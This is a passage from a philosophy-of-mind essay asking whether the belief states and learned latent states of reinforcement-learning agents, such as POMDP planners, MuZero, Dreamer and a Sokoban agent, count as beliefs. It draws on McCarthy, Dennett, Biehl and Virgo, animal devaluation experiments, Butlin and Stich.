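| Dreamer (DreamerV3) | In part: probabilities over learned codes, of which the agent keeps one sample | Yes, with random outcomes | No | Reconstruction, reward, continuation and KL losses for the model; mainly imagined returns for the actor and critic |
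| MuZero | No, a hidden vector | Yes, with one outcome per action | Yes, tree search | Reward, value and the search's choice of moves |

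## The case that state estimates are beliefs because they steer action

In the tiger problem, the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left rises and falls with the evidence. It can be high when the tiger is on the right, and together with the payoffs it determines whether the agent opens a door. Functionalists, who define mental states by what they do rather than what they are made of, think this is most of what belief is. On their account, a belief is a state that tracks how things are and combines with what the agent wants to produce behaviour.

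In 1929, the philosopher Frank Ramsey called a belief a map of neighbouring space by which we steer. David Armstrong took up the image in *Belief, Truth and Knowledge* (1973). A traveller can use one map to reach many destinations, and will go astray if the map is wrong.

The filter in the four-square corridor is close to a literal map that steers action. After two moves east without seeing the goal, the agent gives a probability of 0.736 to the fourth square, against the east wall. The goal is in the third square, so the agent should now go west. If the reward were for staying at the east wall, it should keep going east, given the same probabilities. If it moves west and again doesn't see the goal, the filter returns (0.74, 0.03, 0, 0.23). One surprising observation has moved most of the probability to the west end of the corridor.

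The exact planner also separates its state estimate from its goals. The filter doesn't use the reward function, so an engineer can change the rewards and recompute the policy without changing the filter. The deep recurrent Q-network doesn't separate the two, because it learns its hidden state by predicting reward and its outputs are already values of actions. If a belief must be neutral about the agent's goals, the exact planner's state estimate is a better candidate than the network's hidden state.

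### Ascribing beliefs from the outside

John McCarthy held in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979) that it is legitimate to ascribe a belief to a machine when doing so expresses the same information about the machine as it would about a person. Ascribing the belief is useful when it helps someone predict, understand or repair the machine. The person ascribing the belief chooses the language used to express it, and need not assume that the machine stores any sentences.

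McCarthy listed criteria for a good set of ascriptions, to limit which beliefs we can ascribe to a machine. The beliefs should include some obvious consequences of one another and be reasonably consistent. They should change in sensible ways, for example through observation. The machine should tend to do what it believes will achieve its goals. Other things being equal, a set with fewer beliefs is better, so we shouldn't ascribe any to a stone. An exact POMDP agent does well by these criteria. It changes its probabilities only by Bayes' rule, they always add up to one, and it chooses the best actions given those probabilities and its rewards.

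The philosopher Daniel Dennett centred his account of belief on prediction. In his "intentional stance", as *A Principle of Intentionality* summarises it, the observer works out which beliefs and desires a system ought to have, given its situation and purpose, and predicts that it will act as a rational agent with those beliefs and desires would. Someone who knows the payoffs and has heard the same sounds as the tiger agent can predict its next action this way without seeing its program.

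The intentional stance is more useful for some systems than for others. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, applies Dennett's approach to goals and notes that a pocket calculator does not qualify as having them. Describing it as wanting to calculate correctly doesn't improve our predictions, since there is no state that it keeps seeking out. But "it wants to capture the queen" can be the best available explanation of a chess program's moves. Philosophers disagree about whether states ascribed on this basis are real. *A Principle of Intentionality* presents beliefs, on Dennett's account, as constructs of the theorist, while Dung, citing Dennett, holds that the patterns in behaviour are objective and that the stance is a way of discerning them.

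Ramsey's map has to be inside the agent. Dennett's stance requires only behaviour, so it attributes the same beliefs to the tiger agent that computes probabilities and the one that only counts sounds. One can now determine mathematically whether the counting agent also has a map inside it.

### When a machine's states can stand for probabilities

Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, start from a machine whose workings are fully known. It has an internal state $m$, receives an input $i$, moves to a new state $m'$, and gives an output $\omega(m)$ that depends only on its state. To interpret the machine, an observer supplies a POMDP and an interpretation map $\psi$, which assigns to each internal state a probability distribution over the hidden states of that POMDP. Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, had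 introduced such maps for systems that only draw inferences. Biehl and Virgo add action and goals. Their interpretation is consistent if

$$\psi(h'\mid m') = \frac{\sum_{h}\kappa(h',i\mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h\mid m)}{\sum_{h,h''}\kappa(h'',i\mid h,\omega(m))\,\psi(h\mid m)} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \omega(m)=\pi^*(\psi(m))$$

Here $\kappa(h',i\mid h,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in hidden state $h$ leads to $h'$ and produces input $i$, and $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy. The equation on the left is the POMDP filter, which requires the probabilities assigned to the machine's internal states to change by Bayes' rule when the machine moves from one state to the next. The equation on the right requires the machine to take the best action given those probabilities.

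The tiger counter can satisfy both. Let $n$ be the number of sounds from the left minus the number from the right, and let the observer interpret $n$ as odds of $(0.85/0.15)^n$ that the tiger is on the left. At $n=2$ this gives a probability of 0.97, and each new sound changes the odds exactly as the filter would. If the machine also opens a door at the counts where the optimal policy would, the interpretation is consistent. The counter's states stand in for probabilities and steer its actions, even though it contains no probabilities itself.

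Biehl and Virgo's article describes a machine whose state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1. The machine gives output 1 when $m$ is below 0.1188 and output 2 otherwise, and it updates $m$ using a few fractions that look arbitrary. For instance, if $m=0$ and the input is 1, the new state is $15/20 - 1/2 = 0.25$. An observer reads $m$ as the probability that a hidden variable has the value 1 in a POMDP due to Edward Sondik. At $m=0$, the variable certainly has the value 2. After output 1, it is equally likely to be 1 or 2, and input 1 has a probability of 1/5 if it is 1 and 3/5 if it is 2. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of $0.1/(0.1 + 0.3) = 0.25$ that the variable is 1, which matches the machine's new state.

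The test requires consistency, not truth. Biehl and Virgo stress that it depends only on the machine, which can therefore pass with a mistaken model of its surroundings. The machine never needs to receive the rewards that the observer ascribes to it, and the hidden states in the model need not exist. But the updating has to be exact, which excludes approximate inference. Learned recurrent states and Dreamer's sampled codes are at best approximations, so few of the agents trained today would qualify.

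### Too many interpretations

Nothing in the counter is specific to tigers, so an observer could equally interpret it as estimating which of two coins someone has put in a box, given noisy reports. The goal isn't unique either, because doubling every reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* acknowledges that some element of choice is unavoidable, and *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) holds that the observer, not the system, chooses the map.

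McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, show how freely an observer can ascribe beliefs and goals to a system from its behaviour alone. In their framework, a system's ascribed goal is to make some success event happen at least once. They prove that every system has an interpretation on which it acts optimally, and that every deterministic system has one on which no other behaviour would be optimal. For the proof, the observer ascribes to the system the belief that it will lose all chance of success if it does anything other than what it actually does. McGregor and colleagues doubt that anyone would find such a belief illuminating, but requiring consistency does not rule it out.

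McGregor and colleagues also show that a system's behaviour can fail to separate its beliefs from its goals. Suppose an agent succeeds at its first step with probability 0.9 and lands in environment X, and otherwise fails and lands in Y, but cannot tell which one it is in. In X, action A would bring a second success, while in Y, action B would bring a first. Since one success is enough, the best choice is always B. An observer who looked only at that choice might conclude that the agent believes it is in Y, although X is nine times as likely. They find that the beliefs they ascribe can always update by Bayes' rule if the observer also assumes, at each step, that the agent has not yet succeeded.

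McCarthy foresaw the worry about uniqueness and compared ascribing beliefs to solving a cryptogram. No one proves that a solution is the only one, yet rival solutions almost never turn up unless the text is very short. This is a fair reply for systems with rich behaviour, and his preference for economical ascriptions could exclude the trick interpretation, a restriction that McGregor and colleagues say their framework still lacks. The tiger counter's behaviour, however, is so simple that, like a very short cryptogram, it may allow rival interpretations. To say that its state is about the tiger, one has to look at its connections to the microphones, the doors and the tiger. Ramsey's map already includes such connections, since it is a map of the agent's own surroundings. The functionalist case is therefore stronger when it includes the agent's causal links to its environment than when it rests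 on consistency or predictive convenience alone.

### The dispute over active inference

A related argument concerns active inference, a theory of the brain that is also used to build artificial agents. On this theory, an agent reduces the mismatch between predicted and actual input through perception, which revises the prediction, and through action, which makes it come true. The mathematics contains "beliefs" but no term for desires, so some philosophers wonder whether the theory abandons ordinary belief and desire.

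Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, concede that models of motor control need not contain desires, but argue that models of decision-making have terms that readily correspond to what an agent desires and how strongly, even if mathematicians call them something else. They illustrate this with a simulated agent that leaves a dark room for different reasons.

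In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum agree about the decision models, which are usually POMDPs. One matrix holds the probabilities of observations, another the probabilities of moving between states, and a third the outcomes the agent prefers. Suppose an agent prefers to see red but sees only blue. Its observation matrix comes to predict blue while its preferences stay the same, so it expects blue but still wants red.

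But Junker and colleagues deny that a Bayesian "belief" is automatically a belief in the ordinary sense, since it is just a probability distribution. Ordinary beliefs ought to change to fit the world, whereas desires call for the world to change, and whether a distribution is a belief or a desire depends on the rest of the system. They also require beliefs and desires to update by different rules. In their view, storing preferences in a separate matrix is not enough if the same evidence revises everything. In simulations by Sajid and colleagues, agents learned their preferences by the same kind of Bayesian updating as their expectations, and came to prefer whatever they encountered most often. Some learned to seek out obstacles because they had bumped into them more often than they had reached the goal.

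Other critics object to models that contain only predictions. Yon and colleagues, in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, argue that explaining behaviour requires separate kinds of state for what is probable and what is valuable. *Active inference and speech motor control* adds that people monitor their movements while making them, but a single prediction cannot represent both where a limb is and where it should go. By contrast, Clark, in *Beyond desire?*, describes desires as webs of prior "beliefs", and Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, calls the dichotomy between belief and desire unnecessary.

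Observations revise an exact POMDP agent's belief state but never its reward function, so the belief state has the direction of fit of a belief. Junker and colleagues count reinforcement learning among the frameworks that compute probabilities and values separately. That is true of the exact POMDP agent but not of the many model-free agents that learn the value of an action without computing any probabilities of outcomes.

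### A test of HOT-3 in language models

Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used a functionalist definition of belief to test HOT-3 directly, though in language models and not in the agents described so far. Their paper, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, defines beliefs as concept representations that emerge inside a model in response to an input. A belief in this sense guides the model's response, but the model need not hold it to be true. The paper treats the model's final answer as its action.

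Researchers asked a model factual questions while suggesting a false answer, such as that the capital of France is New York. To measure how strongly each answer was present, they copied the model's internal state at many points in its reasoning into a separate run and had the model describe what the state was about. They then checked whether each description mentioned "Paris" or "New York". The score is the true answer's share of mentions minus the false answer's share.

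| What came before the question | Gemma-3 27B, median score | Llama-3.3 70B, median score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A neutral mention ("New York is a city") | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The false claim from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The false claim from an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The false claim with no source | −0.35 | 0.21 |

The false claim moved the score much further than the neutral mention, so the measure picks up more than the presence of a word. To test whether these states affect the answer, the researchers added an internal state that encoded the answer the model had not chosen to the rest of the model's reasoning. Across Gemma and Llama and two kinds of question, this shifted the balance between the two answers in the intended direction in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases, compared with 50% by chance.

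To test the second half of HOT-3, Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave each model 30 examples labelled with how strongly one of the answers was present in its internal states, then asked it to label new cases as low, medium or high. On the factual questions, the models were right 42% to 54% of the time, against 33% by chance, and they predicted their own states better than each other's. When the researchers injected the false answer into Gemma's internal states without changing the text, its "high" labels for that answer rose from 17% to 47%. Llama also followed instructions about conflicts more closely when the conflict was high, meaning that both answers were strongly present. When told to defer to the user, it adopted the false answer in 39% of low-conflict cases and 53% of high-conflict cases. When told to trust its own knowledge, it adopted the false answer in 11% and 7% of those cases.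 The researchers call this supportive evidence of monitoring, but say that confirming a separate monitoring mechanism would take further work on how the models compute.

The experiments are good evidence that these internal states respond to input and influence output, but weaker evidence that the states are beliefs, because the definition does not distinguish believing something from considering it. A model deciding between "Paris" and "New York" counts as believing both. Questions with two competing answers also do not test whether the belief system is general.

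The definition would cover nearly any agent's internal states if it were applied to reinforcement learning. The hidden state of the deep recurrent Q-network emerges in response to the screen and guides the joystick. The hidden layers of the original deep Q-network do the same, even though that network keeps no memory between decisions. If all such agents meet the belief requirement of HOT-3, the requirement can't be used to distinguish between them. The measure itself would not transfer to these agents, since it detects only what a model can put into words.

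### The thermostat

Critics usually object that thin definitions of belief imply that thermostats have beliefs. McCarthy accepted this implication. Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024) reprints a passage in which the philosopher John Searle recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy answered that it had three: that the room is too hot, that it is too cold, and that it is at the right temperature. Searle called the exchange his favourite example of exaggerated claims about computers.

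McCarthy's position in his paper is more qualified than the anecdote suggests. He concedes that no one needs beliefs to understand a thermostat, and describes the ascription as partly a provocation. But when his house was too hot upstairs, he considered whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat was wrong about the water. In fact, a controller had "tried" to shut off the flow, but a valve was stuck. The vocabulary of belief helped him sort out the possible faults. That makes the ascription useful to the person doing the repairs, but HOT-3 requires the system itself to rely on its signals.

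One reply to Searle is that being a belief is a matter of degree. Dung adopts conditions from Albert Newen and Tobias Starzak that fit this approach. On these conditions, beliefs are informational states that are sufficiently separate from motivation and can combine, to varying degrees, with other information and with different motives. They have some internal structure, such as parts that stand for objects and properties. The system that has them can also take in new information, group it by object or situation, and adjust its states to new evidence. A thermostat scores close to zero, because "too cold" is already defined relative to the set temperature and leads to one response. The exact POMDP agent scores higher on separation from motivation and on adjusting to evidence, but it scores poorly on structure because its list of states is unstructured. Dung thinks it conceivable that some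 present or near-future model-based agents meet all the conditions.

If belief comes in degrees, saying that a thermostat has a trace of it is no more absurd than saying that a puddle has a little depth. But this doesn't set a threshold, so someone applying HOT-3 still has to decide how much belief is enough.

The other way is to require a richer capacity for error. A thermostat with a lamp under it will switch off the heating in a cold house. We could say that it has misrepresented the room or that it has correctly registered the warm air around its sensor. Nothing about the thermostat settles which, because only one chain of causes leads to its state. The tiger agent combines many sounds, any of which may mislead it, and later sounds can overrule earlier ones. The sounds all depend on the tiger's position, so it is more natural to say that the agent's state is about the tiger and that an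 unlucky run of sounds has made it wrong. The agent can be wrong in this way even when every component works properly, and it can recover.

This reply separates the filter from a simple thermostat, but only slightly. A thermostat that pooled readings from several rooms over an hour would also pass its test, and so would the counter. Such systems can also correct only errors that fall within the possibilities an engineer has provided. If someone swaps the microphones, the tiger agent will assign steadily more probability to the wrong door. Anyone who thinks a tally of sounds is not enough for belief has to require something more, such as planning with the estimate, or what the philosopher Stephen Stich called inferential promiscuity, a belief's capacity to combine with any other belief in reasoning.

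## The case that planning with a model is what makes a belief

Suppose the tiger agent has heard two sounds from the left, assigns a probability of 0.97 to the tiger being behind the left-hand door, and has one decision left. Its best choice is to open the right-hand door. Before it acts, someone swaps the rewards, so that opening the tiger's door earns 10 and opening the other door loses 100. The tiger hasn't moved, and the agent's probability is still 0.97.

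| Action | Expected payoff, original rewards | Expected payoff, swapped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Open the left-hand door | about −96.7 | about +6.7 |
| Open the right-hand door | about +6.7 | about −96.7 |
| Listen | −1 | −1 |

An agent that plans with the new rewards opens the left-hand door at once. An agent that follows a policy stored under the old rewards opens the right-hand door and loses about 97 on average. Both can run the same filter and reach the same probability, 0.97, that the tiger is behind the left-hand door. But the planner keeps that probability separate from the rewards and combines them only when choosing an action. The stored policy already has the old rewards built in, so it only specifies opening the right-hand door when the probability is high enough.

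This difference is the basis of a middle position, on which a representation is belief-like when the agent uses it to predict the results of its actions, separately from how much it wants those results. This requires more than tracking the world and steering action, since the stored policy does both, but less than holism, since the planner needs to use its estimate only to decide what to do. The position fits the lenient reading of HOT-3, because an agent that reasons from its representations to a choice relies on their being accurate.

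### The animal experiments behind the criterion

The psychologists Heyes and Dickinson proposed a test of this kind for animals in 1990 and restated it in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995). On their test, we should explain an animal's action by beliefs and desires only if experiments show that the action comes from the rational interaction of a desire and an instrumental belief, which is a belief about what the action will cause.

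They illustrate the need for such a rule with a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal meant food, and pecked at it. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked, so the signal stopped predicting food and the pecking died out. Once the bird stopped, food followed the signal again, and the pecking came back. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. If the bird had pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, getting food without pecking should have corrected that belief, but the food restarted the pecking.

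Heyes and Dickinson also ask how anyone could know that a bee's "cognitive map" means something to the bee and not just to the human observer. They answer that the map has to control behaviour that is rational given what the map represents. Well-adapted behaviour is not enough, because evolution can make an animal look rational in its natural surroundings whatever goes on inside it. So the experimenter has to change the usual connection between action and result. Training can likewise make an artificial agent look rational on its training task whatever goes on inside the agent, so good performance on that task is weak evidence.

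The best-known test changes the value of a reward. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food and gave them another food whether or not they pressed. They then conditioned an aversion to the lever's food in the experimental group and to the free food in the control group. Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, add that the rats had pressed for sucrose pellets and that lithium chloride injections created the aversion by making them ill. Finally, the rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered anything. In both of Adams and Dickinson's experiments, rats with an aversion to the lever's food pressed less than the control rats.

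No pellets arrived during the test, so a rat could not learn from it that pressing now led to something unpleasant. The rat apparently had to combine two things it had learned at different times, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. General queasiness cannot explain the result, because the control rats had acquired a comparably strong aversion to the other food.

A reward can also gain value. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) describes thirsty rats that pressed a lever for either water or a sodium solution when they had no need of salt. When the rats later became short of salt, those that had earned the sodium solution pressed more eagerly, even if the lever delivered nothing. This resembles the swapped tiger rewards. The rats had learned a fact about the lever that was irrelevant to what they wanted at the time, and used it once their wants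 changed.

According to Dolan and Dayan, a goal-directed action must reflect knowledge of the relation between the action and its consequences, and the animal must want the outcome when it chooses. A habit is a response that past rewards have reinforced, and it continues after the reward has lost its value. Long practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit. Dolan and Dayan report an experiment by Tricomi and colleagues in which people with little training adjusted when a reward lost its value, while people with extensive training did not. Persisting after the reward has lost its value is therefore evidence about that particular action, not about the whole creature, since someone who drives to their old office out of habit still believes that the firm has moved.

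Devaluation results can also mislead in both directions. Balleine and colleagues trained rats to perform two actions in sequence for a sucrose solution and then made them ill. The next day, in a test without sucrose, the rats performed less of the second action but no less of the first. In another experiment, the first action declined only in rats that had been able to taste the sucrose again after the illness. Balleine and colleagues conclude that the action closest to the reward responds to a Pavlovian process, in which signals of food directly affect behaviour, and that the earlier action depends on how the animal has experienced the reward. So responding may drop quickly without any belief about what the action causes, and it may stay the same only because the rat has not yet changed its desires. *The evaluation of devaluation* (Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2026) gives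 a similar warning about experiments on people, in which a devaluation that is too weak makes goal-directed actions look like habits.

### The same distinction in reinforcement learning

In 2005 Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan connected these experiments with reinforcement learning. They proposed that goal-directed actions come from model-based methods and habits from model-free ones.

A model-free rat would store a single number for pressing the lever, say 10. After the aversion forms, the number is still 10, and it can fall only if the rat presses, gets a pellet and dislikes it. A model-based rat stores the fact that pressing leads to a pellet, and looks up the pellet's current value when it has to choose. If that value is now −5, the rat stops pressing without having to try the lever again. Dolan and Dayan describe model-free control as retrospective, because its values summarise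 past rewards without recording what they were. Model-based control is computationally demanding, because the tree of possible futures soon becomes too large to search.

Gläscher and colleagues, in a study that Dolan and Dayan review, tested people in an experiment close to the tiger example. They taught people which states followed which choices before telling them what the final states were worth. At first, people chose appropriately, which they could not have done using values stored from earlier rewards. Their reliance on the model then declined quite fast. In a related task by Daw and colleagues, a mixture of model-based and model-free learning explained people's choices best. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015) combined the two research traditions in a study titled with its conclusion, *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*.

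It is less clear that passing a devaluation test requires reasoning. De Wit and Dickinson (2009) argue in *Associative theories of goal-directed behaviour* that associations can capture the psychology of belief and desire. In one kind of theory, thinking of a goal reminds the animal of the action that has produced it before. In another, thinking of a possible response reminds the animal of its outcome. A defender of the planning criterion can accept this, because a chain of associations that leads the agent from an action to its outcome, and then to the outcome's present value, meets the criterion. But such a chain is a very simple mechanism, and anyone who expects belief to involve richer inference will want more.

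### Butlin on agency and acting for reasons

Patrick Butlin, the first author of the study that proposed HOT-3, has used this distinction to separate two grades of artificial agency. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) begins with the philosopher Fred Dretske's account of action. Suppose a bird's visual system goes into a certain state when red pellets are in view. The bird pecks at some, finds them good, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske counts the pecking as an action because the bird learned it partly as a result of the correlation between that state and the pellets. He even says that the bird in this state believes there are red pellets in front of it.

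Butlin objects that this account includes too much. AlexNet, a network that learned to sort images into 1,000 categories, also acquires internal states that correlate with pandas and produce the label "panda". Yet it pursues no goal, and its labels don't affect which image comes next. Butlin therefore proposes that a system is an agent if and only if it has learned to produce some outputs selectively, through a process sensitive to their instrumental value. The process must use information about how outputs affect later inputs, and must serve to increase some form of feedback, such as reward, over a whole episode.

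Ordinary reinforcement learning, including its model-free forms, meets these conditions, so the deep recurrent Q-network is an agent in Butlin's minimal sense. A system remains an agent if engineers freeze it after training, because its outputs still result from the right kind of learning. But a network trained by supervised learning to copy an agent's moves is not an agent, even if it behaves identically, because the instrumental value of those moves played no part in the network's own learning, though it did shape the agent it copied.

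In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) holds that a higher grade of agency requires a model of the environment. He argues that systems which use such a model for forward search are capable of something that "may reasonably be called action for reasons". He assumes that agency takes a range of forms, so his claim need not put these systems on a level with people.

His earlier article includes a simple system of this sort called R-Max. It keeps one table of the state it expects after each action in each state, and another of the reward it expects in each state. It calculates the total reward of every course of action up to a fixed number of steps ahead and begins the best one. Butlin describes this as a combination of learning, which fills in the tables, and reasoning, which selects the action. Because facts and rewards are in separate tables, someone could replace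 only the reward table, and R-Max would act on the new rewards at its next move. Q-learning, the model-free method behind the deep Q-network, doesn't separate them in this way, so its table might record that going left is worth 8 but not what is on the left.

Some definitions of agency already include a model. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) holds that the essential property of agents is their ability to model the counterfactual outcomes of their actions. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, require action grounded in beliefs and desires, and coherent action that follows from a world model. A purely model-free system would apparently not be an agent under these definitions. Butlin's two grades are more useful for HOT-3 because they let us call a system an agent and then ask separately whether beliefs guide it.

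### The exact planner, MuZero and the recurrent Q-network

An exact POMDP planner passes the test of swapped rewards if it calculates the consequences of its actions from the current belief state each time it acts. If it uses plans stored in advance, as such planners usually do, it opens the wrong door until someone recalculates them. The belief state is the same in both cases, so on the planning criterion, whether 0.97 is a belief depends on what the rest of the system can do with it.

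On Butlin's account, the exact planner also isn't an agent, because it only finds the best policy for a model that a programmer supplied and has learned nothing. It would therefore fail HOT-3, despite having the most explicit state estimate and the cleanest separation of facts from rewards. It could meet this objection by learning its transition and reward functions, as R-Max does in worlds it can fully observe.

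MuZero learns its model and searches with it before every move, so it meets Butlin's condition for acting for reasons. It separates facts from values less well, because it predicts where its actions lead mostly in terms of reward. Its dynamics function returns a predicted reward together with the next hidden state, and its value estimates depend on the rewards it was trained with. If someone changed the rewards, there would be no separate list of outcomes to attach the new ones to, and MuZero would keep searching with its old predictions until further play corrected them.

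The deep recurrent Q-network appears to fail on both counts. It outputs just the values of moves, so it could adjust to new rewards only through new experience.

### Dreamer, which plans in training and acts without planning

Dreamer is the hard case, because it uses its world model to train the actor but does not search with the model when choosing actions. If the rewards changed just before Dreamer acted, the actor would still follow what it had learned from the old ones. Shea (2008) describes immediate and high sensitivity to devaluation as the signature of the goal-directed system, and Dreamer's actor has no such sensitivity. By the psychologists' definition, it acts from habit. Exercising a disposition does not count as reasoning just because reasoning once produced it. Someone who worked out long ago that the lift is quicker than the stairs, and who still heads for it after reading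 that it is out of order, isn't acting on what they now believe about the lift.

However, brains seem to do something similar. When a rat rests or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus that represent places can fire in sequences that trace routes forwards or backwards. Dolan and Dayan report a suggestion that a model-based system is then training a model-free one. Dyna, a reinforcement learning method, works this way, and Dreamer's training uses a similar principle. Dolan and Dayan also mention an experiment in which people behaved as if such training had taken place during an earlier phase of learning. If beliefs could guide action only through a search at the moment of choice, many human actions that we ordinarily explain by beliefs would not be guided by them.

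The lever experiment also does not rule out this kind of offline learning. Adams and Dickinson prevented their rats from learning anything new from pellets at the lever, but the rats could still have reworked what they already knew between the illness and the test. If Dreamer learned that an outcome was now bad, updated its reward predictor, and had time to train its actor on imagined sequences, it could pass a test of the same design without trying the action again. The agents that relearned a lost task from a frozen world model show that such a model can hold enough information to rebuild a policy.

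A defender of Dreamer can also draw on Butlin's treatment of frozen agents. Butlin rejects the idea that only reasoning "in the moment" makes an output an action, partly because neither AlexNet nor the deep Q-network does much of it, yet he counts the deep Q-network as an agent and AlexNet as not one. On his account, they differ in how they came to respond as they do. If a history of learning can make an output an action, perhaps a history of imagining consequences can make it an action for reasons. But this goes further than Butlin does, because his argument about history concerns minimal agency, and he connects acting for reasons with forward search.

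It seems best to assess Dreamer both with and without its training process. While training continues, the whole system responds to a change in reward by working through predicted consequences. This is a slow form of what the criterion requires, since it takes many updates and does not happen within one decision. A Dreamer agent that engineers have frozen and deployed cannot do this. Some will object to the criterion because switching off training leaves the latent state and the next action unchanged, and so should not turn a belief into something less. Defenders of the criterion can reply that the frozen agent can now use the state only to trigger what it has already learned to do, which was the problem with the stored tiger policy.

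### Intentions without a model

In *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality*, Ashton and Franklin (2025) deny that purposeful action needs planning. They compare model-free agents with "System 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's name for fast, intuitive thinking, but warn that many psychologists doubt the division into two systems. People often act intentionally without deliberating first, and the law holds them responsible for those actions.

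Ashton and Franklin apply the legal philosopher Antony Duff's definition of intention. Someone acts with the intention of bringing about an outcome if they want it, believe that the action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. A reinforcement learning agent that earns reward for an outcome could count as wanting it. If training has made an action more likely because it tends to produce the outcome, one might say that the agent believes the action might produce it and acts because of that belief.

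They then concede, "Perhaps we are stretching belief too far." A model-free agent has no model, so it doesn't know whether its action can bring about the outcome. As an alternative, they consider another of Duff's tests, which says that an agent intends the effects without which it would consider its action a failure. An agent with a value function might pass, since it expects a certain amount of reward and can register a shortfall. But it can't tell from the shortfall which outcome failed to occur. A recurrent Q-network that scores no point registers the same kind of error whether its paddle was too slow or the ball took an unexpected bounce.

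The argument from habit has a further difficulty. Ashton and Franklin rely on the philosopher Markus Schlosser, who accepts that habitual actions can be intentional, but only if the agent consciously formed a relevant intention then or earlier. Consciousness aside, Dreamer's actor meets something like this condition because it learned from predicted consequences, whereas a purely model-free agent never predicted any. Ashton and Franklin suggest that such agents may count as intentional only when considered together with the environment that trained them. This may be adequate for a court that wants to know what an algorithm was for, but HOT-3 is about what guides the agent from within, so the information about consequences would have to be in the agent and not just in its training data.

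Dretske's bird is a stronger challenge to the planning criterion. The bird learned to peck in response to a visual state because that state indicated red pellets. Indicating them is now the state's job, and it can be wrong when something else red turns up. On Dretske's account that is enough for a belief, without any planning. A defender of the planning criterion can reply that the bird can use this belief only to trigger pecking. If the pellets became disgusting, the bird would have to peck and taste one before it changed its behavior. Whether that is a poor sort of belief or no belief at all depends partly on how we use the word, but an agent fits HOT-3 on the lenient reading only if it can use the state in reasoning.

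### Planning that nobody designed

The verdicts so far depend on what the designers built. But a network can learn procedures that no one built into it, and a recurrent network can carry out several steps of computation before it acts.

Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for such procedures in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent has recurrent layers that update several times before each move, and it learned by a model-free method, without a world model or a search algorithm.

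The researchers trained probes, which are simple linear readouts, on the agent's internal activity. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, these predictions formed a route for the player and for each box, and the agent often had this route before it made the moves. Over successive internal updates, the agent extended and revised the route in a way that resembled a search working from the boxes and the targets at the same time.

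A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's internal activity to represent a different route. The agent then tended to follow that route, which shows that the internal plan helps determine what the agent does. During training, these plans emerged at about the same time as the agent became able to solve more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

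So "model-free" describes how an agent learned, and does not settle whether it considers consequences when it acts. There is a good case that the Sokoban agent meets the search half of the planning criterion, but any verdict on the recurrent Q-network is provisional until someone examines its hidden state in the same way. The Sokoban evidence doesn't show that the agent separates facts from values. Bush and colleagues changed the agent's plans but not its rewards, and every plan they found served the one goal it had learned, getting boxes onto targets. An agent could be very good at finding routes to that goal and still be unable to use what it represents about the boxes if its goal changed to keeping them off the targets.

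## The case that these are task-bound estimates and not beliefs

The Sokoban agent may represent where every box is going and yet be able to use this information only to push boxes onto targets. A sceptic takes that as a reason to deny that the agent has beliefs about the boxes. People also carry information that guides one process and isn't available to any other, and we don't ordinarily call it belief. The sceptic thinks that belief states and latent states are information of this kind.

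### Information that isn't belief

Stich (1978), in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, called such information subdoxastic, meaning that it helps to cause beliefs without being a belief itself. His example comes from Julesz's experiments on depth perception, in which each eye sees a pattern of random black and white dots. If the two patterns are identical, the viewer sees no depth. If the experimenter shifts a section of one pattern sideways, that section seems to stand in front of the rest or behind it. The visual system must have registered the mismatch between the two retinal images, but the viewer knows nothing about it and notices only the depth.

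Speakers can likewise tell a grammatical sentence from an ungrammatical one without being able to state the rule. Suppose, as Stich does for the sake of argument, that your language system stores a certain rule, and that you come to believe that if this rule holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believed the rule, you would probably conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Merely storing the rule doesn't lead you to that conclusion, even though it helps you understand sentences. If a linguist works out the rule and believes it, she can draw this conclusion and many others.

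Stich calls beliefs inferentially promiscuous because, given suitable other beliefs, almost any belief can play a part in an inference to any other. Subdoxastic states have few such connections, in either direction. The state that registers the mismatch between the eyes can lead only to beliefs about apparent depth and perhaps a few other features of the scene, and probably no belief can produce it. You could come to believe, from an instrument or someone you trust, that a dot on your left retina is out of place, but this would not put your visual system into the corresponding state.

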